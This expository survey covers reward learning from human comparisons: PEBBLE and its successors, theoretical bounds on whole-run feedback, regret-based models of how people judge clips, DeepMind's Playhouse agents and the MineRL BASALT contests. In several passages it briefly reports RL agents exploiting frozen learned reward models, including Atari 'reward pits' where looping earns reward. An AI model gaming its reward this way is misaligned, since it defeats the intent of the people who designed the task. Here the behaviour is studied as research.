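| Tasks | Steps per clip | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running, Walker and Quadruped walking | 50 | 400, 700 or 1,400 | A program |
| Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door, pressing a button | 10 | 2,500 to 10,000 | A program |
| Sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer | 10 | 25,000 or 50,000 | A program |
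| Swinging a pole on a cart | 1 second | 50 | The authors |
| Hopper backflip | 1 second | 50 | The authors |
| Quadruped waving a front leg | 1 second | 200 | The authors |
| Walker using both legs | 1 second | 200 | The authors |

With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE did as well on the locomotion tasks as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A modernised version of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on all six arm tasks. These results are averages of ten runs, so they are more reliable than the single human runs of 2017.

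When Lee and colleagues added the two changes one at a time on the Quadruped, recomputing the rewards improved performance greatly, and the exploration phase improved it further. Exploration also helped the older method on two of the three locomotion tasks. Choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty beat random choice on the Quadruped and on most of the harder arm tasks, but made little difference on the easier ones. This may partly explain why studies of uncertainty-based selection disagree.

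Teaching the backflip took 50 human answers, compared with 900 in 2017. However, in both cases the authors judged their own robot, and there was no true reward for checking whether the two backflips were equally good. The Walker is a more useful case. When trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, but with 200 human comparisons it learned to use both legs.

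People answered none of the comparisons for the arm tasks. At 750 labels an hour, the 50,000 comparisons in the largest budget would take them 67 hours, assuming they could judge ten steps of an arm's movement as easily as a second or two of Pong. They might also have to answer up to twice as many comparisons as a program, as on some of the 2017 robot tasks.

### Later savings, and who gave the answers

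Researchers have built a series of methods on PEBBLE to get more from each label. In 2023, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues used the agent's unlabelled experience to train part of the reward model (*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*). The model's first layers learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, which requires no human answers. Only the last layer has to learn from the comparisons. The idea is that two actions with similar consequences should get similar rewards, so an answer about one also helps predict the reward for the other.

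Metcalf and colleagues' main claim is that 50 labels do as well on the three locomotion tasks as 500 did with existing methods. The table below shows each agent's return, averaged over training, as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved. They trained the prediction in two ways, by matching the next state directly and by picking it out from among other states. They also tested three other extensions of PEBBLE. SURF adds guessed labels and altered copies of clips, RUNE has the agent explore where the reward model is uncertain, and Meta-Reward-Net adjusts the reward model based on how well the policy performs.

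| Task and labels | PEBBLE | Matching | Picking out | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | PEBBLE with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.74 (500) |
| Quadruped, 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.56 (500) |
| Cheetah, 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.86 (500) |
| Button press, 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.66 (10,000) |
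| Sweep into, 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 (10,000) |

On this measure, the tenfold reduction in labels relative to PEBBLE holds for the Quadruped. The Walker and Cheetah come close, given that runs varied by about 0.1 to 0.3. On the two arm tasks, one version of the method failed completely and the other fell short of PEBBLE with four times as many labels. No method did best on every task. A simulated teacher gave all the answers, sometimes with deliberate errors.

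PAWS trains the agent from recordings instead of letting it practise. Taranovic and colleagues trained a network to estimate a clip's advantage, meaning how much better its actions are than what the policy would normally do. The agent then imitates each clip with a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage. Every step in a clip gets the same weight, so the method doesn't need to assign credit to individual steps.

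With 500 synthetic comparisons, agents trained with PAWS succeeded in 78% of attempts on average across the ten arm tasks, compared with 57% for agents that only imitated the recordings and about 74% for the best earlier method. Success fell to between 63% and 67% when the network gave each step its own weight. With 50 comparisons, PAWS reached only about 51%, compared with 46% for imitation.

These counts are much smaller than the thousands PEBBLE used on similar tasks, but the problems are different. The recordings already contained good attempts, so the agent had to recognise and copy them rather than discover them by trial and error. Taranovic and colleagues also based the labels on an expert policy's evaluation of each action, which may be more informative than comparing total rewards.

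In a test of PAWS with human comparisons, ten participants who were not authors each compared 50 pairs of clips on two tasks, and each of the ten training runs used one participant's answers. The better version of PAWS succeeded in 86% of attempts to open a door, compared with 77% for the best competing method and 74% for imitation. At pressing a button, it scored 57% against 55%, well within the margin of error, so the human evidence supports its advantage on only one of the two tasks.

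In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) returned to learning by practice. Their agent learns a model of its environment from scratch and plans towards behaviour that is either promising or uncertain, on the theory that both are worth showing to a judge. A program again did all the judging. The agent's success rate, averaged over training on ten arm tasks, was 76%, compared with 61 to 63% for the alternatives. When the agent kept its planner but no longer chose pairs this way, the average fell to 69%. Most of these tests gave every method the same number of labels, so they are better evidence of faster learning from a given number of labels than of how few labels would be enough.

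The 2025 methods of Brown and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues also save labels by adding demonstrations, but their training comparisons on robot tasks came from programs or a vision-language model. Testing on an oracle is a particular problem for methods that select uncertain pairs. The pairs a reward model is least certain about often contain two nearly equal clips. An oracle ranks these correctly however small the difference, but a person may see no difference, as with the close pairs in Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment. A method could therefore save many oracle labels but far fewer human labels.

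### What theory proves about long runs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, for recorded data, the disadvantage of judging a whole run instead of scoring every step need not grow very rapidly as runs get longer, even though judging a whole run seems much less informative.

The proof depends on how well the recordings cover what a new policy would do. Suppose a path has 20 forks, and the recorded agent went left half the time at each one, while the new policy always goes left. The new policy's complete route is then about a million (2²⁰) times rarer in the recordings than in its own behaviour. But if the branches rejoin after every fork, each left turn is only twice as rare. Earlier analyses of learning from whole runs depended on the ratio for complete routes, which can grow exponentially with the number of forks. Jia and colleagues showed that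 the ratio for individual turns is enough.

A reward model can overrate the first half of a run and underrate the second half by the same amount, and still get the total right. But if the recordings contain many runs through the same middle state, that first half also leads into other second halves, where the errors don't cancel. A model that gets the totals right across all of these runs must therefore be nearly right about the parts.

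For runs of H steps whose total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

where C is the coverage ratio for single steps, N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted chance of failure and n is the number of recorded runs. For a fixed error, n grows with H³, so doubling the length of the runs requires at most about eight times as many. Squaring the number of candidate rewards less than doubles n, which suggests that a richer choice of goals need not be ruinous in itself. Feedback on every step can still be better by some power of H, but not exponentially better.

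This result covers numerical scores for whole runs. For comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the error bound gains a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the range of possible total rewards. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given error then grows with V² × e^(4V), so raising V from 1 to 2 multiplies it by about 218. Jia and colleagues note that the exponential comes from the Bradley-Terry model itself. It arises because, as in the clip-length example, answers about very unequal clips are nearly certain and reveal little about the size of the difference.

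The proof assumes that the recordings cover every step the new policy might take, so it does not apply when a new agent exploits a frozen reward model through behaviour the recordings lack. It may also seem to conflict with PAWS, where values for single steps worked badly. Jia and colleagues suggest that such gaps come from the algorithms rather than from missing information. Another possible explanation is that the PAWS recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expected single-step weights to do better if the quality of actions varied at random within a clip.

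*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to agents that gather their own data. The number of runs its algorithm needs also grows with H³, which is within about one factor of H of a leading method that receives a reward at every step. A version that uses comparisons has the same guarantee, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. It compares a run that begins with the agent's current policy to a run of a fixed reference policy each time.

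Cubic growth can still be enormous. At 15 steps a second, an eight-hour run has 432,000 steps, and going from 1,000 steps to that length multiplies H³ by about 80 million. The theorem gives an upper limit under its assumptions, so it doesn't predict how many comparisons a practical system would need or show that eight-hour tasks are feasible.

Chen and colleagues also found problems in which whole-run feedback requires exponentially more runs than step-by-step feedback, even though each run lasts only two steps. The reward in these problems depends on d unknown numbers. The number of runs needed grows roughly with d² if the learner sees the reward at each step, but at least exponentially in d if it sees only the total. Seeing only the total makes the task as hard as a known search problem in which almost every choice looks equally worthless. Comparisons of whole runs may therefore not be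 enough, even when the runs are short.

Their algorithm fits the reward and the agent's long-term value estimates together. They also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring according to it, as most practical systems do, can get stuck where new runs reveal nothing about the model's mistakes. In the worst case, no number of runs is enough. The joint method is difficult to compute for large networks, although Chen and colleagues found a simpler version for environments in which each action always has the same effect.

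## What people mean when they prefer one clip

The Bradley-Terry fit treats a person's choice as a noisy report of which clip contains more reward. It assumes that the person adds up the reward in each clip and ignores everything outside it, including how the agent got there and what will probably happen next. Christiano and colleagues also left out discounting, so in their formula reward counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. If people judge in some other way, the fit still produces a reward model, but its outputs measure something other than reward.

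### The instructions of 2017

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors instructions that largely matched the formula. The contractors were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw happen in it. In the Atari games, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including whether it had more lives left or had reached a more advanced level. A clip that began after the agent had died counted as average play, since nothing good or bad happened in it. A clip that showed the death, or might contain a frame of it, counted as definitely bad. The contractors also had to play each game for five minutes first, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

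Some of the robot instructions don't fit a simple sum of rewards, though. For the Hopper, judges were told to prefer the clip where the robot moved further right, and to consider its height only if the clips were roughly tied. In a sum, enough extra height would make up for a shorter distance. For the Reacher arm, staying a medium distance from the target was better than being near it for a while and then far away. If the distances are 1 and 1 in one clip and 0 and 2 in the other, both add up to 2, but their squares add up to 2 and 4. The instruction therefore fits a summed reward only if the penalty grows faster than the distance.

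The contractors didn't always keep to the instructions either, as when they rewarded near misses in Enduro.

### Equal reward, different endings

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards a gate 10 metres away. In two clips, it starts from the same place and covers 3 metres. Clip A ends on open ground, and the robot can still earn the other 7 points. Clip B ends next to a cliff. The robot loses 2 points backing away before it can go on, so it can earn at most 5 more. The robot earns 3 points in each clip, so the summed-reward formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but most people would probably choose A.

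Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the reward summed over a clip its partial return. They proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V(s) be the most reward an agent can still collect from state s. If each action always has the same effect, then

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

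The regret is 10 − (3 + 7) = 0 for clip A and 10 − (3 + 5) = 2 for clip B. The formula for the choice keeps its shape, but now the clip with less regret is more likely to win:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

This gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), so the person picks A about 88% of the time.

When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues calculate a clip's regret by adding up how much worse each action is, on average, than the best one available. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high partial return but has positive regret, because buying it was a poor decision.

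The two measures can also rank clips in opposite orders. In one of the paper's examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car that escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the second car loses points within its clip, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

### A test with human judges

Knox and colleagues tested both ideas on people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They also lost 1 or 2 points for each move, depending on the road surface, gained a point for a coin and lost a point for a roadblock. The participants saw these points as dollars, practised driving, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step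 clips.

The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a comprehension survey and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers.

Since the researchers had set the reward themselves, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check which predicted people's answers better. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret was the better predictor, but it left much of what people chose unexplained. The gap between the two measures might be smaller on ordinary clips, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which they disagreed.

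A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant. People still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects, which they wouldn't do if they only added up the reward they saw.

The researchers then learned rewards from the answers under each assumption. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret version led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both versions always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret version usually scored slightly higher. But 375 of the answers came from a second round of data collection, done only to help the partial-return version. Without those answers, the partial-return version led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

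### What a clip of fixed length can hide

The participants saw only three-step clips, so the study doesn't show whether people judge longer clips the same way. Knox and colleagues proved that if a judge adds up reward and never makes a mistake, no fixed clip length is long enough for every task.

Suppose a robot can leave a building by dropping off a ledge, which loses it 10 points for damage, or by going down two ramps. If it loses 4 points on each ramp, the ramps are better, at 8 points in total, but if it loses 6 on each, the drop is better. A judge who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because one ramp loses fewer points than the drop. No number of these answers can show which route the robot should take. Comparing two-step clips would be enough here, but the same problem would occur in a building with three ramps.

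A judge who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does, but the method then relies on people making mistakes in exactly the pattern the formula assumes.

Judging by regret avoids the problem. When each ramp deducts 4 points, the drop has a regret of 2 and the first ramp has none. When each deducts 6, the first ramp has a regret of 2 and the drop has none. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify the best policies, because a clip has no regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. However, the judge has to know which actions are optimal.

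### When a program mistakes regret for reward

Most programs assume that people judge clips by their total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a program learns if people actually judge by regret. The number it learns for each step is then the optimal advantage, which is regret with a minus sign. The best action gets 0 and every other action gets less. In the cliff example, the numbers for clip B's steps would total −2, although the robot earned 3 points during them.

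If the program learns these advantages exactly, using them as a reward doesn't change which policies are best, because the highest possible total is 0 and an agent can reach it only by taking a best action at every step. It also makes learning easier, because each mistake immediately lowers the total. In simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from an advantage fitted to 100,000 synthetic answers than from the true reward. This may partly explain why the 2017 method worked as well as it did, and it resembles the helpful shaping in Ant and Enduro.

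Small errors cause the trouble, because the comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point. If the model gives the best actions 0.1 instead of 0, an agent that can repeat a loop of such actions has no reason to finish the task. If it gives them −0.1, the agent may end the run too early. With exact advantages, a loop could never earn a positive total, so the reward pits in Atari could not have formed.

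Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent did better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total reward and whether the best policy ended the episode.

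Adding clips that continue past the end of a run, where the reward is always zero, partly corrected the model's zero point. The 2017 experiments largely avoided the issue by removing early endings. But many practical tasks end, and the researchers warned against concluding that the usual assumption is safe.

An advantage also depends on what the agent can do next. If someone builds a fence along the cliff, the robot no longer has to back away, but a model that learned advantages will still penalize it for stopping there. The true reward, 1 point per metre, would stay the same.

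The opposite mistake, assuming that judges compare regret when they actually add up reward, can be worse. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. It loses 2 points whether it takes two steps towards the goal or two steps away, so a judge who adds up reward calls the clips equal. A program that assumes the judge compared regret would infer that walking away is as good a decision as approaching.

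### Whether judges keep the same standard

Both assumptions require people to apply the same standard throughout training. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) found signs that they don't, using ratings from 50 people who watched agents learn a bowling game, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Instead of comparing clips, these people rated the agent continuously from −1 to 1, for 5 minutes in bowling and 10 minutes in each of the other games.

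The same person often gave similar behaviour very different ratings, especially in the two longer games. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward an agent for trying and later expect it to succeed. Their evidence is a set of plots in which an image-recognition network places similar-looking behaviour close together. The plots show inconsistency but not its cause, which could also be inattention or details that matter to a person but that the network does not capture.

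To fix this, they turned the ratings into comparisons. They paired up the 10 ratings in each 5-second window, in which a person's standard has little time to change. This gave 45 pairs per window, and they counted differences below 5% of the rating range as ties. Reward models trained on these pairs worked better than models that predicted the ratings directly, provided the person's feedback was good. Combining all 50 people's models by voting gave good results more reliably, and in the harder games it beat a reward designed by experts.

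Clip comparisons avoid part of this problem, because a person who becomes stricter is stricter about both clips. They don't help if the person changes their mind about what makes a clip better. Someone who prefers bold exploration in the first hour and safe play in the second will give contradictory answers, and the reward model has to average them unless researchers discard the old ones.

### Asking for reasons

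A choice between two clips doesn't show whether the person cared about the outcome, the decisions or the position at the end. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues therefore also asked for reasons in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In 350 comparisons between runs of a simulated off-road vehicle, the judge picked the better run and ticked labels such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the labels. The agent then trained on an ordinary task reward plus the learned reward, with the learned reward weighted by 0.1 or 0.2.

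The researchers also tested a smoothness penalty, which discourages large rewards and sudden changes between steps. Three people then compared the resulting runs without knowing which method had produced them.

| Reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by people, weight 0.1 | Preferred by people, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
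| Choices and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with smoothness penalty | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothness penalty | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped a great deal when the model otherwise had only the choices to learn from. The smoothness penalty helped at least as much without taking any of the judge's time. Adding reasons to the penalty brought no consistent improvement, though Nayak and colleagues got the widest clearance from obstacles by using both. Their labels described general qualities of a run, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasons could separate a judgment of the outcome from a judgment of the agent's decisions.

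### Changing the judge or the formula

Another way to close the gap is to get people to judge as the formula assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried this with the delivery van. When people were shown each clip's partial return or regret, their choices followed the displayed number more closely. Showing these numbers isn't possible in practice, because calculating them requires knowing the reward in advance.

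Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with ten people in each group. Those trained on partial return followed it closely in their answers, so they apparently did not cause the poor learned rewards mentioned earlier. The researchers attributed those rewards to the kind of ambiguity that the ramps illustrate.

The researchers then used the van to train people to judge by either partial return or regret, and had them judge clips of a spaceship in a different grid world. The partial-return training still affected their judgments, but the regret training had no measurable effect, perhaps because learning both the calculation and a new world was tiring. Even so, regret fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained to use it.

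The easiest change is to reword the question. Three groups of nine people each answered a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved answers slightly but measurably towards partial return. The question about decision-making changed answers too little to distinguish from chance, but both rewordings improved the learned rewards.

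Since people already lean towards regret, it may be easier to change the formula. But V depends on the reward, so a program has to recompute the best behaviour whenever its reward estimate changes. In the 2022 study, Knox and colleagues approximated V from a set of ready-made policies, which was slower than fitting summed reward and would be hard in complex environments. Contrastive preference learning (2023) avoids the calculation by learning a policy directly from regret-based comparisons. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, on the grounds that people compare an answer with better ones they can imagine.

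Regret may assume too much about the judge, because it requires knowing how well the agent could have done. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people consider the reward in the clip and the agent's prospects at its end, without comparing every action with the best one. Knox and colleagues had tested a similar formula on the van data, and the rewards learned with regret were as good or better. They had deliberately made the best route hard to see, so a rough sense of good driving seems to have been enough. People may lack even a rough sense of good performance on tasks beyond their own skill.

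The choice between partial return and regret matters less when people compare complete runs. If two runs start in the same state and both finish the task, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so the two formulas always favour the same run as long as chance plays no part. Complete runs take longer to judge, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them in their reward-repair method partly to avoid errors from a wrong assumption about how people judge.

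## Longer tasks in simulated worlds: the Playhouse and Minecraft

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind's Interactive Agents team trained agents on human judgments of five-minute episodes, each about 175 times as long as an Atari clip. The agents worked in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house with furniture and toys, where a person could ask them for almost anything the house allowed. The episodes were harder to compare because they did not share a starting point or a task.

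In every episode, one player (the setter) gave instructions or asked questions in everyday language, and another (the solver) responded. The setter might ask for a tower of white objects, a row of yellow fruit or the colour of a nearby chest. A hand-written reward would have to cover every way of phrasing and fulfilling such requests, and define what counts as "near".

The team first recorded pairs of people playing as setter and solver, then trained an agent to imitate the solvers. This agent was often competent. People then acted as setters for the agent, and in some episodes a second person watched and took over the controls whenever the agent failed, so those recordings showed mistakes followed by corrections.

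### Marking moments instead of comparing clips

Earlier reward learning methods would have asked people which of two episodes was better. Abramson and colleagues found this hard to judge in the Playhouse, because one episode might show an agent stacking objects in the bedroom and the other an agent answering questions about a sofa. The problem is mostly absent for language models, because they can answer the same prompt twice. The team could have reset the house and asked the setter to repeat the requests, but two long interactions can diverge even from an identical start. With a real robot, someone would also have to put the objects back before each repeat.

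Raters therefore judged one episode at a time. They could move back and forth through the video and dialogue, and they marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each counted as progress. Picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over counted as regression. Raters also marked whether each of the solver's remarks was right and relevant.

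Raters made about 14 marks per episode, and most episodes had a single rater. The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 30,000 hours of footage. Watching all of it at normal speed would take one person about 15 years of full-time work, although the raters could skip through the dull parts.

### From marks to rewards

Abramson and colleagues converted the marks into comparisons between earlier and later moments of the same episode. They treated a mark of progress between two moments as the rater's preference for the later one. They call this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model.

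A network estimates a utility U(t), which measures how well the episode has gone up to time t. It takes into account everything the solver has seen and heard so far, including the instruction. For two moments t₁ and t₂, with t₂ the later, the loss depends on the marks between them:

| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) |
| Only negative | −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) |
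| None | C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² |
| Both kinds | The program skips the pair |

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and C is a constant weight. Suppose the network assigns a utility of 1.0 before the agent picks something up and 1.5 afterwards. If the rater marked the pickup as progress, the loss is −ln σ(0.5) = 0.47. If the rater marked it as a mistake, the loss is −ln σ(−0.5) = 0.97, and training pushes the second utility down. The loss in the third row keeps the utility steady while nothing notable happens.

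One mark can supply many comparisons. Ten moments before a positive mark and ten after it, with no other marks nearby, give the network 100 ordered pairs. But these pairs all come from one judgment, so they contain much less information than 100 separate judgments.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Before discounting, these rewards add up over an episode to the final utility minus the initial one. The program never compares two episodes, so the utilities in one could all be 10 points higher than those in another. This doesn't affect the reward, which uses only differences within an episode.

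This definition also partly protects against the reward pits that formed in Atari. As with potential shaping, an agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, provided the utility returns to its old value each time. But the utility depends on the whole history, so the network could assign a higher utility to the second pickup than to the first.

The team also tried a more direct method, in which a network predicted where a rater would place marks and the agent received the predicted marks as rewards. Agents trained this way did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than agents trained on changes in utility.

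### Training on replayed requests

People could not act as setters for all of the agent's practice, so the team replayed recordings of human setters. The program recreated the house from the start of a recorded episode and repeated the setter's words and movements step by step, while the agent could act differently from the original solver. A replayed setter can't respond to what the agent does, so the agent could not learn to ask a clarifying question and use the answer.

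The reward model started as a copy of the imitation agent, with an extra output for utility. In a third of the episodes, the program replaced the instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode to create an example of bad behaviour. Without these examples, the reward model might have learned to reward competent-looking behaviour whatever the setter had asked for. The new agent also started from the imitation agent and continued to imitate human solvers while it trained on the learned reward.

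In the final test, people gave the agent live instructions for five minutes and judged whether it had succeeded. Its success rate was 89%, about 93% of the rate people achieved in the same role. It did significantly better than the imitation agent and finished tasks sooner.

The team also collected 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to find requests the agent would struggle with. People again rated the new agent above both the imitation agent and an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks did well on those six but poorly on the 162 scenarios. This is stronger evidence for learning from people than most of the Atari results, because here a scripted reward was available and training on it worked less well.

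There was little sign of reward hacking. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, which the agent never trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent, so the predicted reward had risen along with real skill. Unlike the new agents that exploited frozen reward models in Atari, the Playhouse agent started with competent behaviour and continued to imitate people, which probably kept it close to the situations that raters had judged.

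### Two rounds of tower building

Abramson and colleagues then tested whether repeating the process would keep improving an agent. They chose one kind of request, building a tower, and let setters decide which objects to use and where to put them. The imitation agent produced 55,000 episodes for raters to mark, which the team used to train a reward model and a first new agent. That agent produced another 66,000 episodes. The team added these to the data, updated the reward model and trained a second agent.

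Each agent was better than the last, and the second scored above humans on a set of tower-building scenarios. This shows that training on people's judgments can produce an agent that outperforms humans on a task that people can do and easily recognise. However, it took a lot of data. If these episodes also lasted five minutes, the two rounds produced about 10,000 hours of footage for a single type of request. The researchers did not measure how much worse the agents would have performed with less data.

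The second round was necessary because, as they put it, feedback of this kind is "local", valid only near the current agent's behaviour.

They also warn of short-sightedness. Raters find it easiest to judge what has just happened, and the loss weights every mark equally. Suppose someone asks for a ball that lies behind a pile of toys. The agent has to knock over or move the toys first, but raters have often marked knocking things over as a mistake, so the agent may avoid what it must do to reach the ball. The agent's discount factor of 0.96 per step adds to the problem, because a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one.

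Abramson and colleagues suggest that judging longer stretches would help with this, but the feedback would then be scarcer. The agents also didn't have to plan as far ahead as the five-minute episodes might suggest. Setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode in the final test, so most tasks took a minute or two at most.

### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward

The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 tested a wider range of methods on tasks that also had no reward. The organisers chose Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world of blocks and build whatever they like. They described four tasks in plain English:

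- Find a cave, without digging down to reach one.
- Build a beautiful waterfall and then take a scenic picture of it.
- Build a pen beside a village house and enclose at least two animals of one kind.
- Build a house in the style of the village, without damaging the village, and give a brief tour of it.

In 2022, the time limits ranged from 3 minutes for the cave to 12 minutes for the house. Teams could use any method, and the organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task. They allowed up to ten hours of human feedback during training, shared among all four tasks.

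BASALT also used human comparisons to score the agents. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better attempt or called it a draw. The organisers converted these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to chess Elo that also estimates the uncertainty of each rating. Only a few teams tried to use human comparisons for training.

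### What won in 2021

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the three best teams used quite different approaches. The winner, KAIROS, combined hand-written rules with two networks. One was trained on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise caves, mountains and animals, and the other imitated how people moved around. The second-placed team, obsidian, used only imitation.

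The third team, NotYourRL, rebuilt the method of Ibarz and colleagues, which starts with demonstrations and then adds a reward model. The team ran short of time, so it replaced human judges with automatic labels. It always ranked clips of a person above clips of the agent, and clips of the agent above random play. Within an episode, it ranked later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it produced no visible improvement, so the team submitted its imitation agent instead.

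As in Rahtz's reproduction, the reward model made accurate predictions but was not useful. The labels are probably why, since a network can distinguish a person from a random agent by how smoothly the view moves, without learning anything about waterfalls. NotYourRL's members suspected something similar and thought that real human feedback would help.

None of the top teams in the 2021 contest used human feedback during training, so the contest did not test the method as Christiano and colleagues had designed it. Shah and colleagues suspected that learning from feedback was hard to start using, partly because teams can't easily tell whether a change has helped without a reward to measure. Judges also had trouble telling which agent was better, and about 80% of their comparisons ended in a draw.

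### How comparisons fared against imitation in 2022

Teams in the second contest had a much better starting point because OpenAI provided VPT, a network that had already learned to play Minecraft from videos. The organisers encouraged teams to improve it with human feedback. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the scores, where higher is better. The table lists the winners, the two teams that worked on learning from comparisons, and some reference points.

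| Entrant | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two human experts | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp | Scripts and image detectors | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying from similar recorded moments | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Improved imitation | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
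| KAIROS | Imitation and comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and comparisons | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp divided each task into parts that a person could script and parts that needed learning. A version of VPT moved its agent around until a detector recognised a cave, an animal or flat ground, and then a script took over. To build a house, the agent followed fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and door. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the moment most similar to its situation and copied what the person had done next.

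KAIROS, the 2021 winner, tried a more ambitious method this time, learning a reward from people's comparisons of videos of the agent while also imitating the demonstrations. KABasalt planned a similar combination, but much of its work went into making VPT compatible with existing reward-learning software. Both teams won research prizes for their ideas but scored slightly below the imitation baseline.

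The gap is too small to show that comparisons made the agents worse, but there is no sign that they helped. One reason may be the limited amount of feedback. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the dataset from the contest, contains 3,049 comparisons that took 273 hours of human work, or about 5.4 minutes each. At that rate, ten hours would yield about 110 comparisons, fewer than 30 per task, and Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule of 6,800 comparisons would take about 610 hours instead of nine.

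Judging for training could go faster, because the contest's judges also had to answer several more questions and explain their choice in writing. But they had to watch whole videos, since a clip of a second or two can't show whether an agent has built a house.

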